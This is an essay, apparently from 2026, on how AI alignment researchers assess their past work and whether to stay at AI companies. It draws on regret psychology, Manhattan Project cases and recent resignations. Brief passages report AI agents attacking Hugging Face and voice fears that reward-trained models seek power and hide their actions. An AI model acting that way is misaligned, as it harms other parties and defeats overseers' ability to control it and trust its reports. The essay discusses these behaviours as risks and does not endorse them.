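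Students who had picked a division that went on to do badly gave it about $13 million on average in the second round of funding. The other groups gave the division chosen in the first round between about $8 million and $9.5 million. A struggling division's greater need for money can't explain the difference, because students who inherited the same failure gave it less. Students who had made the choice themselves most likely gave more because they wanted to prove it right, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

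The finding is well known, but the evidence for it is mixed. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that a particular researcher is doing it.

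Working in a team may not help much. Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) ran a similar exercise with 183 people, some deciding alone and some in groups, and saw much the same pattern in both (*Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*). Giving the later decision to someone else may help more. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tried this in a working organisation rather than with students, and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*).

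For RLHF, the equivalent would be to ask someone who had no part in developing the method whether a company should base its next safety plan on it. Its inventors should give evidence because they know more about it, but they should not make the decision alone.

### Regret over things done and not done

*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) gives researchers a reason to doubt that they can judge how much harm their work did by how bad they feel about it. Earlier experiments had found that people feel worse about a loss they caused by acting than about the same loss from doing nothing. For example, someone who sells a share just before its price soars will feel worse than someone who never bought it. But when Gilovich and Medvec asked people about the biggest regrets of their lives, most named something they had failed to do. They concluded that people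 regret actions more at first and omissions more in the long run.

In one of their studies, people compared their worst action and worst omission of the past week, and then of their whole lives. They split about evenly on which they regretted more from the past week, but 84 percent regretted the omission more over their whole lives. Silicon Canals points out that this figure came from only 32 people. When Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the original studies in 2022 with 988 Americans, three supported the pattern, with weaker effects, but the repeat of this study of people's own recent and lifelong regrets did not.

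The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that long-term regrets about omissions were mostly wistful and not very painful. He and his opponents, Gilovich and Medvec, settled part of the argument by running studies together. Their paper, *Varieties of regret*, reports that regretted actions mainly produce "hot" emotions such as anger, and that regretted omissions produced wistfulness in some cases and misery in others.

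Someone who helped to launch ChatGPT might therefore have felt worst in the spring of 2023, when the race was just starting. By 2033 she may hardly think about the launch, but deeply regret never objecting to it in a meeting. Any harm from the launch could have grown over those ten years even as she came to regret it less.

In "A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0" (2007), the psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters argue that people dislike regret enough to try to get rid of it and to avoid it in advance. People may reverse a decision they regret or learn from it, but they may also look for justifications, deny that they were responsible, or avoid finding out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A researcher who says that someone else would have done the same work may have good evidence for this or may just want to feel better, and may not know which.

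Zeelenberg and Pieters had earlier compared two Dutch lotteries. In one, the winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Expected regret influenced whether people intended to play that lottery, but not the ordinary one. Young alignment researchers who turn down a job at an AI company are in a similar position to those who didn't buy a ticket, because they will read about what their friends achieved there, and perhaps what their friends' shares are worth. Those who accept will never see what they would have done elsewhere.

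Marks similarly argues that the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of not doing it, so people who review their own impact will tend to favour action, especially action that gives them more power to act again.

### What studies of moral injury can show

Some alignment researchers may feel something worse than regret, known as "moral injury". The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay used the term in the 1990s for what he saw in American veterans of the Vietnam War whose commanders had betrayed their sense of what was right. In 2009, the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues widened it to cover the lasting harm that people may suffer after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Symptoms include shame, withdrawal and an inability to forgive oneself. During the Covid pandemic, researchers applied the idea to nurses and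 doctors who had to ration care or keep families away from the dying.

The measured link with mental illness is modest. In 2018 Victoria Williamson and colleagues combined studies from several occupations and found that exposure to such events accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in symptoms of post-traumatic stress and about 5 percent for depression. Most of these studies questioned people only once, and depressed people may remember their conduct as worse than it was, so part of the link could come from the illness affecting memory.

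These studies give a reason to take distress among AI researchers seriously, but they can't show how common it is. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seen the family he shot, whereas an alignment researcher worries about contributing, through other people's decisions, to a catastrophe that has not happened. Shay's original idea may fit researchers better. Someone who joined a company because its leaders promised to put safety first, and then watched them race competitors, could feel betrayed without having done anything wrong.

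Moral injury also doesn't show whether the work was harmful, because it depends on what people believe they have done. A researcher may be unable to sleep because he wrongly thinks he has doomed everyone, or feel no distress after making a catastrophe more likely.

### Irving's unease

Research on the opinions of people in the field has often focused on topics other than guilt. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about strategy. Personal statements reveal more about guilt, though the people who write them are unlikely to be typical.

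In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving explains why he left DeepMind for the British government's institute in 2024. He had found the arguments for safety work inside companies "uneasy to live in day to day", and at the institute he found it "a personal relief to be doing work I'm confident is good overall."

He doesn't say that he regrets his earlier work. He left partly out of unease, but also because he thought technical safety research was moving too slowly, which he told TIME was why he needed to work on coordination instead. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured the move. The post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs, so he had a reason to dwell on how good the change felt.

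Irving may have felt uneasy because he had noticed a weakness in the arguments before he could say what it was. Ngo believes something like this happened to him at DeepMind in 2019, when he got very little done, which he now attributes to alienation from the work. But acting on good arguments can also make people uneasy. A surgeon who is right to operate may still hate cutting and feel relieved to move to a desk job. Irving's later choices suggest that he did not come to see technical work as a mistake. In 2026 he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his reasons for joining still held, but that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit of that kind.

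### Ngo's case against marginal arguments

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers were especially exposed to rationalisation because they justified their work by asking what difference a project would make at the margin, compared with a world in which they did not do it. Such worlds are easy to invent. A researcher with a good job offer can imagine that a careless rival will take the job if she refuses, or that the company will listen to her in a crisis. She can also imagine that her work will speed up a race, but she has less reason to dwell on that possibility. Even if every scenario she considers is plausible, her conclusion can still be biased because she considers mainly those that favour taking the job.

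Long chains of justification make it easier to misjudge one's own work. Ngo distinguishes work on the hard parts of alignment, work meant to lead to such work, and work one step further removed. In his history, which he admits is stylised, Christiano's early theory was aimed at the hard parts, RLHF was meant to lead to more work on them, and Amodei's larger models were meant to help with RLHF. Suppose that larger models had an even chance of making RLHF research much better, that better RLHF research had an even chance of producing a way to supervise superhuman AI, and that this method had an even chance of working. The larger models would then have a one-in-eight chance of helping to solve the hard parts of alignment, but they would be certain to speed up AI.

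Ngo also blames the field's social norms. People in the field were afraid to criticise powerful people in public and deliberately assumed that others meant well, so nobody established openly who was reasoning in good faith. He borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's distinction between AI systems that are saints, schemers and sycophants (those that seek short-term approval). He thinks people become sycophantic by flinching from any cynical thought about someone powerful.

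Ngo thinks silence did harm because outsiders misread it. He cannot find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while he worked there. If everyone knew that employees never criticise their employer, they would infer nothing from Christiano's silence. But people who respected him could take it as approval.

Ngo says that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. When he found his old vote against Shimi's post, he was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was." When Altman told him that faster progress would help safety, he avoided considering that Altman might not mean it. He does not want much credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because the company had dissolved the team he worked with. He thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige.

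He says alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of their size, and he does not think they are worse than other people. But he objects that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend cannot be trusted with great power, however earnest they are.

### Whether anyone can identify a rationalisation

Explaining an opponent's view by his motives is risky. One commenter on Ngo's essay thinks simple disagreement explains more. The commenter argues that someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research will mind much less about making them capable sooner, and needs no hidden motive to join a company that does so. Other commenters suggest motives that people hardly hid, such as the excitement many researchers feel about AI. One of these commenters remembers Amodei staying up late to write code when he was new to machine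 learning, and saying he thought he could be really good at it.

Selection could also produce what Ngo describes without much self-deception. Suppose 10 people in a field of 100 care mainly about power and are far keener than the others to run things. Ten years later they may hold most of the top jobs. An observer who looks at the leaders will think the whole field has been corrupted, although the other 90 are still doing what they set out to do.

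Ngo's theory is also hard to test. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Hilton had left OpenAI for a small organisation working on alignment theory, which is surprising if they wanted money and influence. Ngo answered that prestige draws people in, that they then do what their colleagues approve of, and that after a few years they gain less by staying. That may be true, but the theory then fits both people who stay and people who leave, so it does little to explain either choice.

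Lukas suggested that Ngo could show people were rationalising by demonstrating that any honest calculation would have gone against them. Ngo replied that he couldn't, because their arguments depend on counterfactuals too hard to evaluate. He relies instead on other signs, such as people never saying which alternative they are comparing their work with, or not reconsidering after an event as large as the release of ChatGPT. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but people can also be vague because they are busy, or fail to reconsider because they are stubborn.

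Ngo wants the field to treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by standing up to an employer. Lukas would rather people did their best to reason about consequences, and sometimes fooled themselves, than have norms strict enough to prevent self-deception. He thinks such norms would require too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. Ngo's rule could also protect the wrong people, because a community that has decided who has integrity will accept weak arguments from those people and reject strong ones from newcomers.

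Another commenter thought that fear of rationalisation should push people the other way, towards standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics. He compared this to the Calvinists, who believed that human nature was thoroughly corrupt and so held to a literal reading of the Bible. But much of the marginal reasoning comes from ordinary economics.

Alignment researchers can't judge their record without asking what would have happened otherwise. Even Ngo's complaint that they sped up AI depends on a comparison with a world in which they didn't. Instead of rejecting such counterfactual arguments, researchers could trust them less when they favour the person making them. For example, an Anthropic researcher who says that it is better for careful people to build dangerous systems could ask whether she would accept this argument from someone at Meta.

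The same suspicion applies to critics. A commenter suggested that Ngo might also be following his incentives, because his essays had probably earned him more respect than he had at OpenAI. Ngo accepts that the money and prestige he got from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends.

### No credit for holding back

Jan Kulveit says the Prague group got little credit for keeping its ideas quiet, and he thinks this is normal because people reward what they can see. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and became well known for his warnings. Kulveit argues that a wiser Kokotajlo would never have joined, and that hardly anyone would then have heard of him.

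As another commenter says, outsiders usually can't tell someone who chose not to work at an AI company from someone who couldn't have got a job there. People who joined early and repented later get the speaking invitations.

Kulveit expects this to distort beliefs as well as careers. People's beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even useful, so few ever think "I will help to kill everyone for money." Clever people just produce better justifications. A commenter named John replied that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would much rather not die, and that he has trained himself to treat the pull of status as a trap. Kulveit believes John can do this, and knows perhaps tens of others who can. But he thinks constant self-denial is unhealthy for most people, and that changing what the field rewards would be better.

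It is difficult to give people credit for ideas they withhold. One commenter suggested that they could publish a hash of the idea, a string of characters computed from the text. Once others had discovered the idea, they could release the text, and anyone could check that it matched. But a hash proves only that someone wrote something down. Another commenter had considered doing this and decided that showing he had a good version of an idea would take too much work, perhaps including experiments. Someone else proposed taking credit away from people who do harm instead, much as governments tax pollution, but this would require estimates of harm that nobody can agree on.

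The lack of credit may not last. Kulveit says his group's funding has increased since the start of 2026 and that it is growing reasonably fast.

People who hold work back can come to regret that too. The commenter who urged EleutherAI to keep quiet about chain-of-thought prompting now doubts that the silence made any difference. He has some reason to doubt it, since others soon published the technique. The written reasoning it produces later gave safety researchers something to monitor, so if the silence had any effect, it may have delayed that research along with other work that used the technique.

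If Gilovich and Medvec are right, a researcher who withheld an idea may regret it more as time passes, because he can always imagine what he might have done with it. This regret doesn't show that he should have published, since he can easily see the papers other people wrote, but nobody can point to the harm his caution may have prevented. He is also tempted to rationalise his decision, because a person who has given up money and recognition will want to believe the sacrifice achieved something.

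### Public retrospectives

Ngo's main remedy is for influential people to write honest public accounts of what they did and what they should have done. He wants individuals, rather than a tribunal, to ask for these accounts and to consider how sincere they are when choosing whom to work for or fund.

In a useful retrospective, the writer would state what they predicted at the time, preferably with a dated document, and what then happened, including the parts that embarrass them. They would also explain what would have changed their decision and whether they could have found it out. An imaginary example might read: "In 2021 I thought our method had a 5 percent chance of leading to a major product within two years, and it did lead to one. If I had put the chance at 30 percent, I would have published the tests and kept the code private. Two colleagues in sales could have told me 5 percent was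 too low, but I did not ask them." Readers can check most of this, and they can learn from it even if they disagree about whether the product was bad for the world.

Christiano's defence of RLHF does some of this. He explained what he had expected of the method, admitted that he had misjudged how large a model the next steps would need, and gave the best argument he knew for thinking that his work had little impact. Someone who cared only about his reputation would not have volunteered that, or ranked himself so high among the people who had accelerated AI.

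Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing it, but calls the arguments "very defensive". He says that the original version didn't even mention ChatGPT, and that Christiano ignored the finding that labelers preferred a small InstructGPT to a much larger GPT-3. Leaving out ChatGPT is a serious fault in an account of how much RLHF sped up AI, although Christiano discussed it at length after Habryka objected. Leaving out the InstructGPT finding matters less, given the doubts about that comparison. Ngo came to take Barnes's doubt more seriously, but he says that if Christiano shared it, he should have explained why.

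Marks, however, finds most of Christiano's arguments sound, and Lukas isn't convinced that the post is a rationalisation. They could be right about the arguments even if Ngo is right about the tone. As a retrospective, though, the post should have included the commercial forecast. Habryka had to rely on memory for what Christiano had predicted, and a written probability from 2020 would have settled the question.

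Few others have written as much. Ngo says that Irving's post about joining the institute is the closest Irving has come, and that many other influential people, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, have written nothing similar. They may have noticed the criticism Christiano received. Ngo singles him out partly because he left such a detailed record of his thinking, and admits that others shaped events in ways that are harder to trace. If people who explain themselves get the most criticism, it is safer to say nothing. Habits of discretion can also outlast a job. The former DeepMind employee who described how the company prepared its researchers for questions about risk said that their communications training still kept them from saying much more.

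Readers could help by criticising researchers who say nothing about their own record at least as hard as those who publish a flawed account of it. Writers could also work with an opponent, as Kahneman did with Gilovich and Medvec. For example, Christiano and Habryka could agree on a list of what each had predicted before ChatGPT, and on which facts would change their estimates. Ngo and Marks have agreed to continue their argument in person. That will probably help them understand each other, but nobody else will learn what either conceded unless they publish the result.

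## When to keep, revise or abandon a commitment

A researcher can't decide what to do now just by judging whether she chose well in 2017. Suppose a man regrets buying a house beside a river that floods. If nobody will buy it from him, he may do best to stay and build a wall. His neighbour may have been right to buy her house, because the river had never flooded before, and may also be right to sell it now.

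Whether someone should have joined an AI company doesn't settle whether she should stay. She may think she should never have joined, yet be the only person there who understands a dangerous flaw in its next model. Or she may have been right to join in 2020 but have no good reason to stay now. Regret is still relevant to the decision, though. If she joined because she believed promises that the company then broke, she should put less weight on its next promise.

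### Why plans should be hard to reopen

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people make commitments partly because they can't think everything through again each day. A researcher who has decided to spend three years on a way of supervising AI can hire a student, turn down other offers and agree with a colleague on who will build what. If she asked every morning whether to carry on, nobody could rely on her. So in Bratman's account, someone who intends to do something treats the question of whether to do it as closed, and reopens it only for a reason.

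Bratman thinks that how readily people should reconsider their plans depends on which habits serve them well over time. Good habits will sometimes lead a person to stick to a plan that he would have dropped if he had thought again. That doesn't necessarily make him irrational, just as a driver who checks her tyres every month isn't careless because one goes flat between checks.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton discusses resolutions, which people make because they expect to be tempted later. Suppose a man resolves on Monday to go running on Saturday, knowing that he will want to stay in bed. If he reconsiders on Saturday morning, he will probably come to believe that one missed run doesn't matter, because temptation changes people's judgement as well as their desires. Holton thinks he can reasonably refuse to reconsider when faced with the temptation that the resolution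 was meant to defeat. But he should reconsider if his reasons for running have gone, if circumstances are very different from what he expected (he has broken his ankle, for example), or if he made a serious mistake when he decided.

The same event can tempt someone to break a commitment and give her a new reason to revise it. Suppose a researcher has resolved to leave her company if it weakens its safety rules. The company weakens them, and in the same week offers her a promotion that would give her a say in the next version of the rules. The promotion acts as a bribe, even if the company didn't intend it as one, but it also changes how much good she could do by staying.

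Deciding when to abandon a difficult project is hard because early failures are normal. The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in "Grit" (2019) that a person who perseveres can reasonably demand more evidence than a detached observer would before concluding that she will fail. Evidence seldom dictates the exact moment to give up, and someone who always gave up at the earliest defensible moment would never finish anything difficult. If three experiments on AI debate have failed, it may be reasonable for a funder to withdraw and for the researcher to continue. She still has to respond to evidence, so she should stop if the next ten fail in the same way.

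Their argument is about whether a project will succeed. It gives a researcher no reason to be slow to accept evidence that the project will do harm if it succeeds. RLHF worked very well, and the main complaint about it is that its success did harm.

### Whether the years already spent should count

Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, which are costs they can't recover whatever they do next. Imagine a researcher who has spent four years on a method. One more year would give her a one-in-five chance of a result worth 10, which is worth 2 on average, while other work would give her something worth 4 for certain. She should switch, and she should switch even if she has spent ten years on the method. If those years have taught her enough to raise the chance to one in two, continuing is worth 5 and she should go on. Her reason is then what she can now do, rather than what she has paid.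 (Escalation of commitment can look just like this from outside.)

In "Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past" (2004), Thomas Kelly challenged the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. He argued that people can reasonably care whether past sacrifices, especially other people's, were in vain, and that what they do next can sometimes determine this. Suppose two workers died while building a bridge. Finishing it would make it true that they died building something people use, and someone can want that while knowing it won't bring them back.

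People who developed RLHF as a first step towards supervising more capable AI might want to take the next step so that their earlier work will have meant something. That wish is decent and might rightly settle a close decision. But continuing redeems the earlier work only if the later work succeeds and does good, and researchers can't ask strangers to bear extra risk for the sake of the researchers' own past. They may also be able to redeem it in other ways, as Galston did when he used his knowledge of plant chemistry to campaign against the spraying.

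### Why Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the atomic bomb when his reason for working on it no longer held. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Early in 1939, while studying the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split, Rotblat realized that a bomb might be possible. He tried to put the idea aside. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, describes months of worry about whether to pursue it. That August he showed his calculations to his old teacher in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein found no obvious mistake and said he would not do such work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany invaded Poland days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool. Once Poland had fallen, he took a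 plan for research on the bomb to his head of department, James Chadwick. He later felt an extra responsibility because he had started this work himself, before anyone recruited him.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explains why he agreed to work on the bomb. He thought the only way to stop Germany from using one was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use it, even against Germany. He later thought this reasoning foolish, since Hitler might have ordered London's destruction from his bunker whatever the Allies threatened. But the argument had a clear condition, because it gave Rotblat no reason to build a bomb if Germany was not going to have one.

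Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in January 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he remembers General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany. In 1989 he gave a much weaker version, in which Groves called subduing the Soviets one purpose of the project. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of a postwar arms race.

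Rotblat did not leave in March. He could see how much money and labour the Americans needed, and doubted that Germany could manage the same in the middle of a war. But in a passage quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he says he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, so he kept working, though unhappily. Then Chadwick told him the Germans had given up.

Accounts disagree about when this happened. Rotblat told Sherwin it was in October 1944, and kept to that date when Sherwin objected that the Americans had no firm evidence until later. An article in The New York Review of Books traces the news to an American intelligence team that entered Strasbourg late that year, which would put it in late November at the earliest. He acted quickly on either date, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve.

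By the time Rotblat left Los Alamos, security officers had compiled a thick file that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. He could show that much of it was invented, because the agents had recorded dates and places that were easy to disprove, but he had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. In 1989 Rotblat said that this was partly true, so he may have had more than one motive.

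Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on the bomb, and his colleagues didn't know why he had left, so they couldn't follow his example. He moved into medical physics so that he could decide how people used his work, and he spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he waited until 1985 to explain publicly why he had left.

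### Why Robert Wilson stayed

Robert Wilson, an American physicist who headed the research division at Los Alamos, did try to raise the question. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes calling a meeting early in 1945 about the impact of the bomb. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that it would cause trouble with the security officers, but came and dominated the discussion. About 20 people asked why they were still building the bomb when the war in Europe was nearly over.

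Oppenheimer reminded them that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. If the bomb was still secret, they would plan the peace without knowing about it. The group didn't trust the army to reveal it, and agreed to finish and demonstrate the bomb so that the delegates would know. They went back to working as hard as before.

This new reason had a deadline, because the conference opened on 25 April 1945 and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June. Wilson and his colleagues did not test the first bomb until 16 July. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, who also worked on the project, recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity* that nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered in May either, and he thought the machinery had trapped them.

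In the same film, Wilson says he would like to think he would have left when Germany was defeated. Given everything he believed before, during and after the war, he says, he cannot understand why he didn't. But he adds that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he did not know of anyone who had left. Rotblat had left months earlier, but was ordered not to say why. If Rotblat had been free to explain, Wilson would have known of at least one example.

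Wilson had been a pacifist, and he said he thought he was fighting the Nazis rather than the Japanese. By his own standards, he no longer had a reason to work on the bomb by May 1945. He regrets never stopping to ask whether he should still be there, which is reasonable whatever one thinks of the bombing of Japan. After the war he gave up his security clearance, as he says in the second part of the film *The Day after Trinity*.

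Rotblat later gathered the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral scruples and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Victor Weisskopf, who came to Wilson's meeting, said that the thought of quitting "did not even cross my mind", according to *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations about the project.

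By Holton's standard, the war with Japan was a reason to reconsider working on the bomb, while curiosity and ambition were temptations. Someone who reconsidered might reasonably have decided to continue, but few people seem to have reconsidered at all. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat says that the purpose of the bomb gradually changed from deterring the Germans to ending the war quickly. He was not an absolute pacifist, and wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if the same situation came up again.

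### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of more powerful models if it could not meet the policy's safety requirements for them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

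Anthropic's defenders can again appeal to replaceability and argue that a pause by one company achieves little when others are close behind. This argument is serious, and if a company comes to believe it, the company should not pretend otherwise.

Competition was predictable, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and a company with a long lead can stop for a month without losing much. Abandoning the promise because competitors are close therefore looks like giving in to the temptation it was meant to resist. Anthropic could have avoided this by saying from the start that it would pause only if it was well ahead, though that promise would have impressed fewer people.

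A promise also differs from a private plan because other people rely on it. Because of the pledge, some may have taken jobs at Anthropic or argued that governments could leave safety to the companies. A woman who drops her own plan to learn Italian owes nobody an explanation, but if she has promised to teach it to her friend's children, she should at least give notice and help find another teacher. Anthropic gave notice, but that couldn't undo anything people had already done because they trusted the pledge.

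In *What just happened?*, Ngo asks people to state their cruxes, the beliefs on which their decisions depend, and then either admit when events disprove them or say publicly that their cruxes have changed. Anthropic did the latter when it published the new policy, but Ngo complains that the company handled an earlier change less openly. Ngo says that Amodei intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities but never discussed this publicly, so employees and outsiders could not easily respond when the company began advancing it. Ngo notes that no employee had publicly resigned over this, and suspects that people had got used to the change gradually.

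### Jacob Coxon and the argument about resigning

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a research engineer at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he had left before his shares vested, so he gave up money. The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation immediately. The resignation prompted Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment research, to say publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people.

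Others had left and spoken out before him. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reports that Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, called the race to human-level AI "a very risky gamble". Leike had left earlier in 2024, saying that safety had come second to "shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo told Nolan's magazine that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks were gone. By 2026, the public had heard many such warnings, and OpenAI was still racing to build human-level AI.

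Coxon's resignation set off an argument about whether objectors should resign. One side said they should stay, refuse harmful work and make the company fire them. This side argued that managers would probably negotiate instead, because dismissing a respected colleague for acting on his conscience would lose them the trust of other staff and perhaps of investors. Refusing every day would also show more conviction than leaving once, and the company would not be free to replace the objector with someone more willing.

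Critics thought the company would give him a comfortable job with no influence and wait for him to make a mistake. Most safety researchers aren't asked to do anything obviously newsworthy. If one of them refused to work because he objected to the company's general direction, his manager could truthfully say that he wasn't doing his job. Critics also said that a resignation is public, whereas staying, refusing some tasks and giving away one's salary is hard for outsiders to check and easy to rationalise.

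Both sides were mostly guessing. One researcher said he had joined OpenAI determined not to work on capabilities and had managed it, but he had an easy-going manager and an established reputation. Someone else asked for comparisons with people who resigned from, or protested inside, the tobacco and leaded-petrol industries, which would have been better evidence than imagined headlines. Coxon's case shows that a resignation can get attention, at least when the person prepares the publicity in advance, as one participant said he had, but later resignations might get less.

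Refusing works best when there is something specific to refuse. An engineer who won't help remove a particular safeguard can explain her refusal in a sentence, and her colleagues can decide whether to join her. If she objects to the whole company, she would do better to leave and say so.

### Christiano goes back to OpenAI

Also in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He can attend meetings of the company's own board but can't vote. He remains an adviser at the American government's centre for testing AI, but he will take no part there in evaluating any models or in anything to do with OpenAI. The government therefore loses his help with evaluations, which he knows unusually well.

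Christiano said he now saw a real risk of losing control of AI very soon. He thought companies might fully automate AI research within several months to several years, which could lead to far more capable systems within months. Developers train models to get as much reward as they can, which he feared could lead them to seek power and hide what they were doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and said these figures were his own judgement rather than the result of a precise model. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make this risk acceptable. He joined OpenAI because he believed it could reduce the risk a good deal if it chose to, for example by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about danger.

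Christiano said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify. Ngo doubted that Christiano could stay neutral, and said that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with too little integrity. He took the appointment as a commitment not to speak frankly about the company, and resigned his membership of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley whose strategy he thought Christiano had influenced more than anyone else.

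Christiano's record partly supports this criticism. Ngo had already complained that people misread Christiano's silence about OpenAI as approval. When readers asked after the announcement, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had not addressed this publicly before. He also said that he held no OpenAI shares. But his statement was much starker about the danger than most of his earlier writing, and it began by saying that OpenAI was not on course to make AI safe, which someone intent on pleasing the company might not have done.

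One reader suggested a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice while others stay independent. That is sensible if those inside have real power. OpenAI has agreed with California's attorney general that the committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. But a model can do harm during training or while only staff are using it. OpenAI's agents did so when they attacked Hugging Face, and the committee's power over releases would not have prevented that.

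Christiano's reasons are good enough to justify trying. But his statement did not say what would make him resign, and he is in a better position than most to say it. He could have written, for instance, that he would resign and explain why if the company released a model over the committee's objection or denied the committee information it had asked for. That would also have answered part of Ngo's complaint, because people would know what to infer if he stayed.

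### What each choice assumes

The people in these cases chose very differently, and each choice depends on an assumption that could prove false.

| Choice | What it gains | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Access to the strongest models | Perhaps more acceleration, and silence that others take for approval | The work helps safety more than it helps the company compete |
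| Stay and object | Colleagues hear the objection from someone they know | Influence, promotion and perhaps the job | Managers would rather change something than lose the objector |
| Move to an outside evaluator or government | Independence from the company | Pay, and some access to models | Someone will act on the findings |
| Leave and speak | Public attention, and freedom to criticise | Money, and knowledge that soon goes out of date | The public will hear something new and can use it |
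| Stop working on AI | No further part in the race | Any good the person could still have done | Other work is at least as useful, or the AI work did harm |

Moving outside the company suits someone who can find faults in AI systems but doubts that her employer will publish them. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can do when a company gives them access. Irving and Christiano both went to work for governments, and Ngo gives them a little credit for it, because he thinks they exchanged one kind of power for another. He may be giving them too little, since a government job, even if it brings power, doesn't tie a researcher's income to one company's model sales.

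Marks has stayed at Anthropic. If he waits for proof that the field's earlier choices made things worse, he could end up never changing what he works on, because nobody can measure the net effect. His other test, whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his research, is easier to apply. A researcher who takes his warning about the bias towards action seriously should be most careful with arguments for staying that conclude she should run a larger team.

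Money limits these choices too. A researcher with a sick child and a visa that depends on her employer cannot resign as easily as a colleague who has sold his shares. She can still decline a particular project or start looking for another job before she needs one.

### Three cruxes written down in advance

*Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908* proposes a way for people to prepare for the decision to stay or leave. They write down their main goals, at least one of which should be specific enough that people they like might disagree with it. Then they list red lines, which would definitely make them leave, and red flags, which would make them think very seriously about leaving.

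Suppose Ruth works at an AI company, where she studies how to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors. In January she writes down three beliefs that justify staying in the job, with a test for each.

| Crux | Test and threshold | What she does if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Her work helps people outside the company | Her team publishes at least half of its safety results within a year | She asks for more to come out, counts again after three months, and moves to an outside evaluator if the share is still below half |
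| Her method can work on stronger models | By the end of the second year it catches at least 70 percent of the errors that outsiders have planted in a stronger model's work | She stays but changes to another problem |
| The company will wait when a model isn't ready | It never releases a model that fails its own published safety requirements | She resigns and says why in public |

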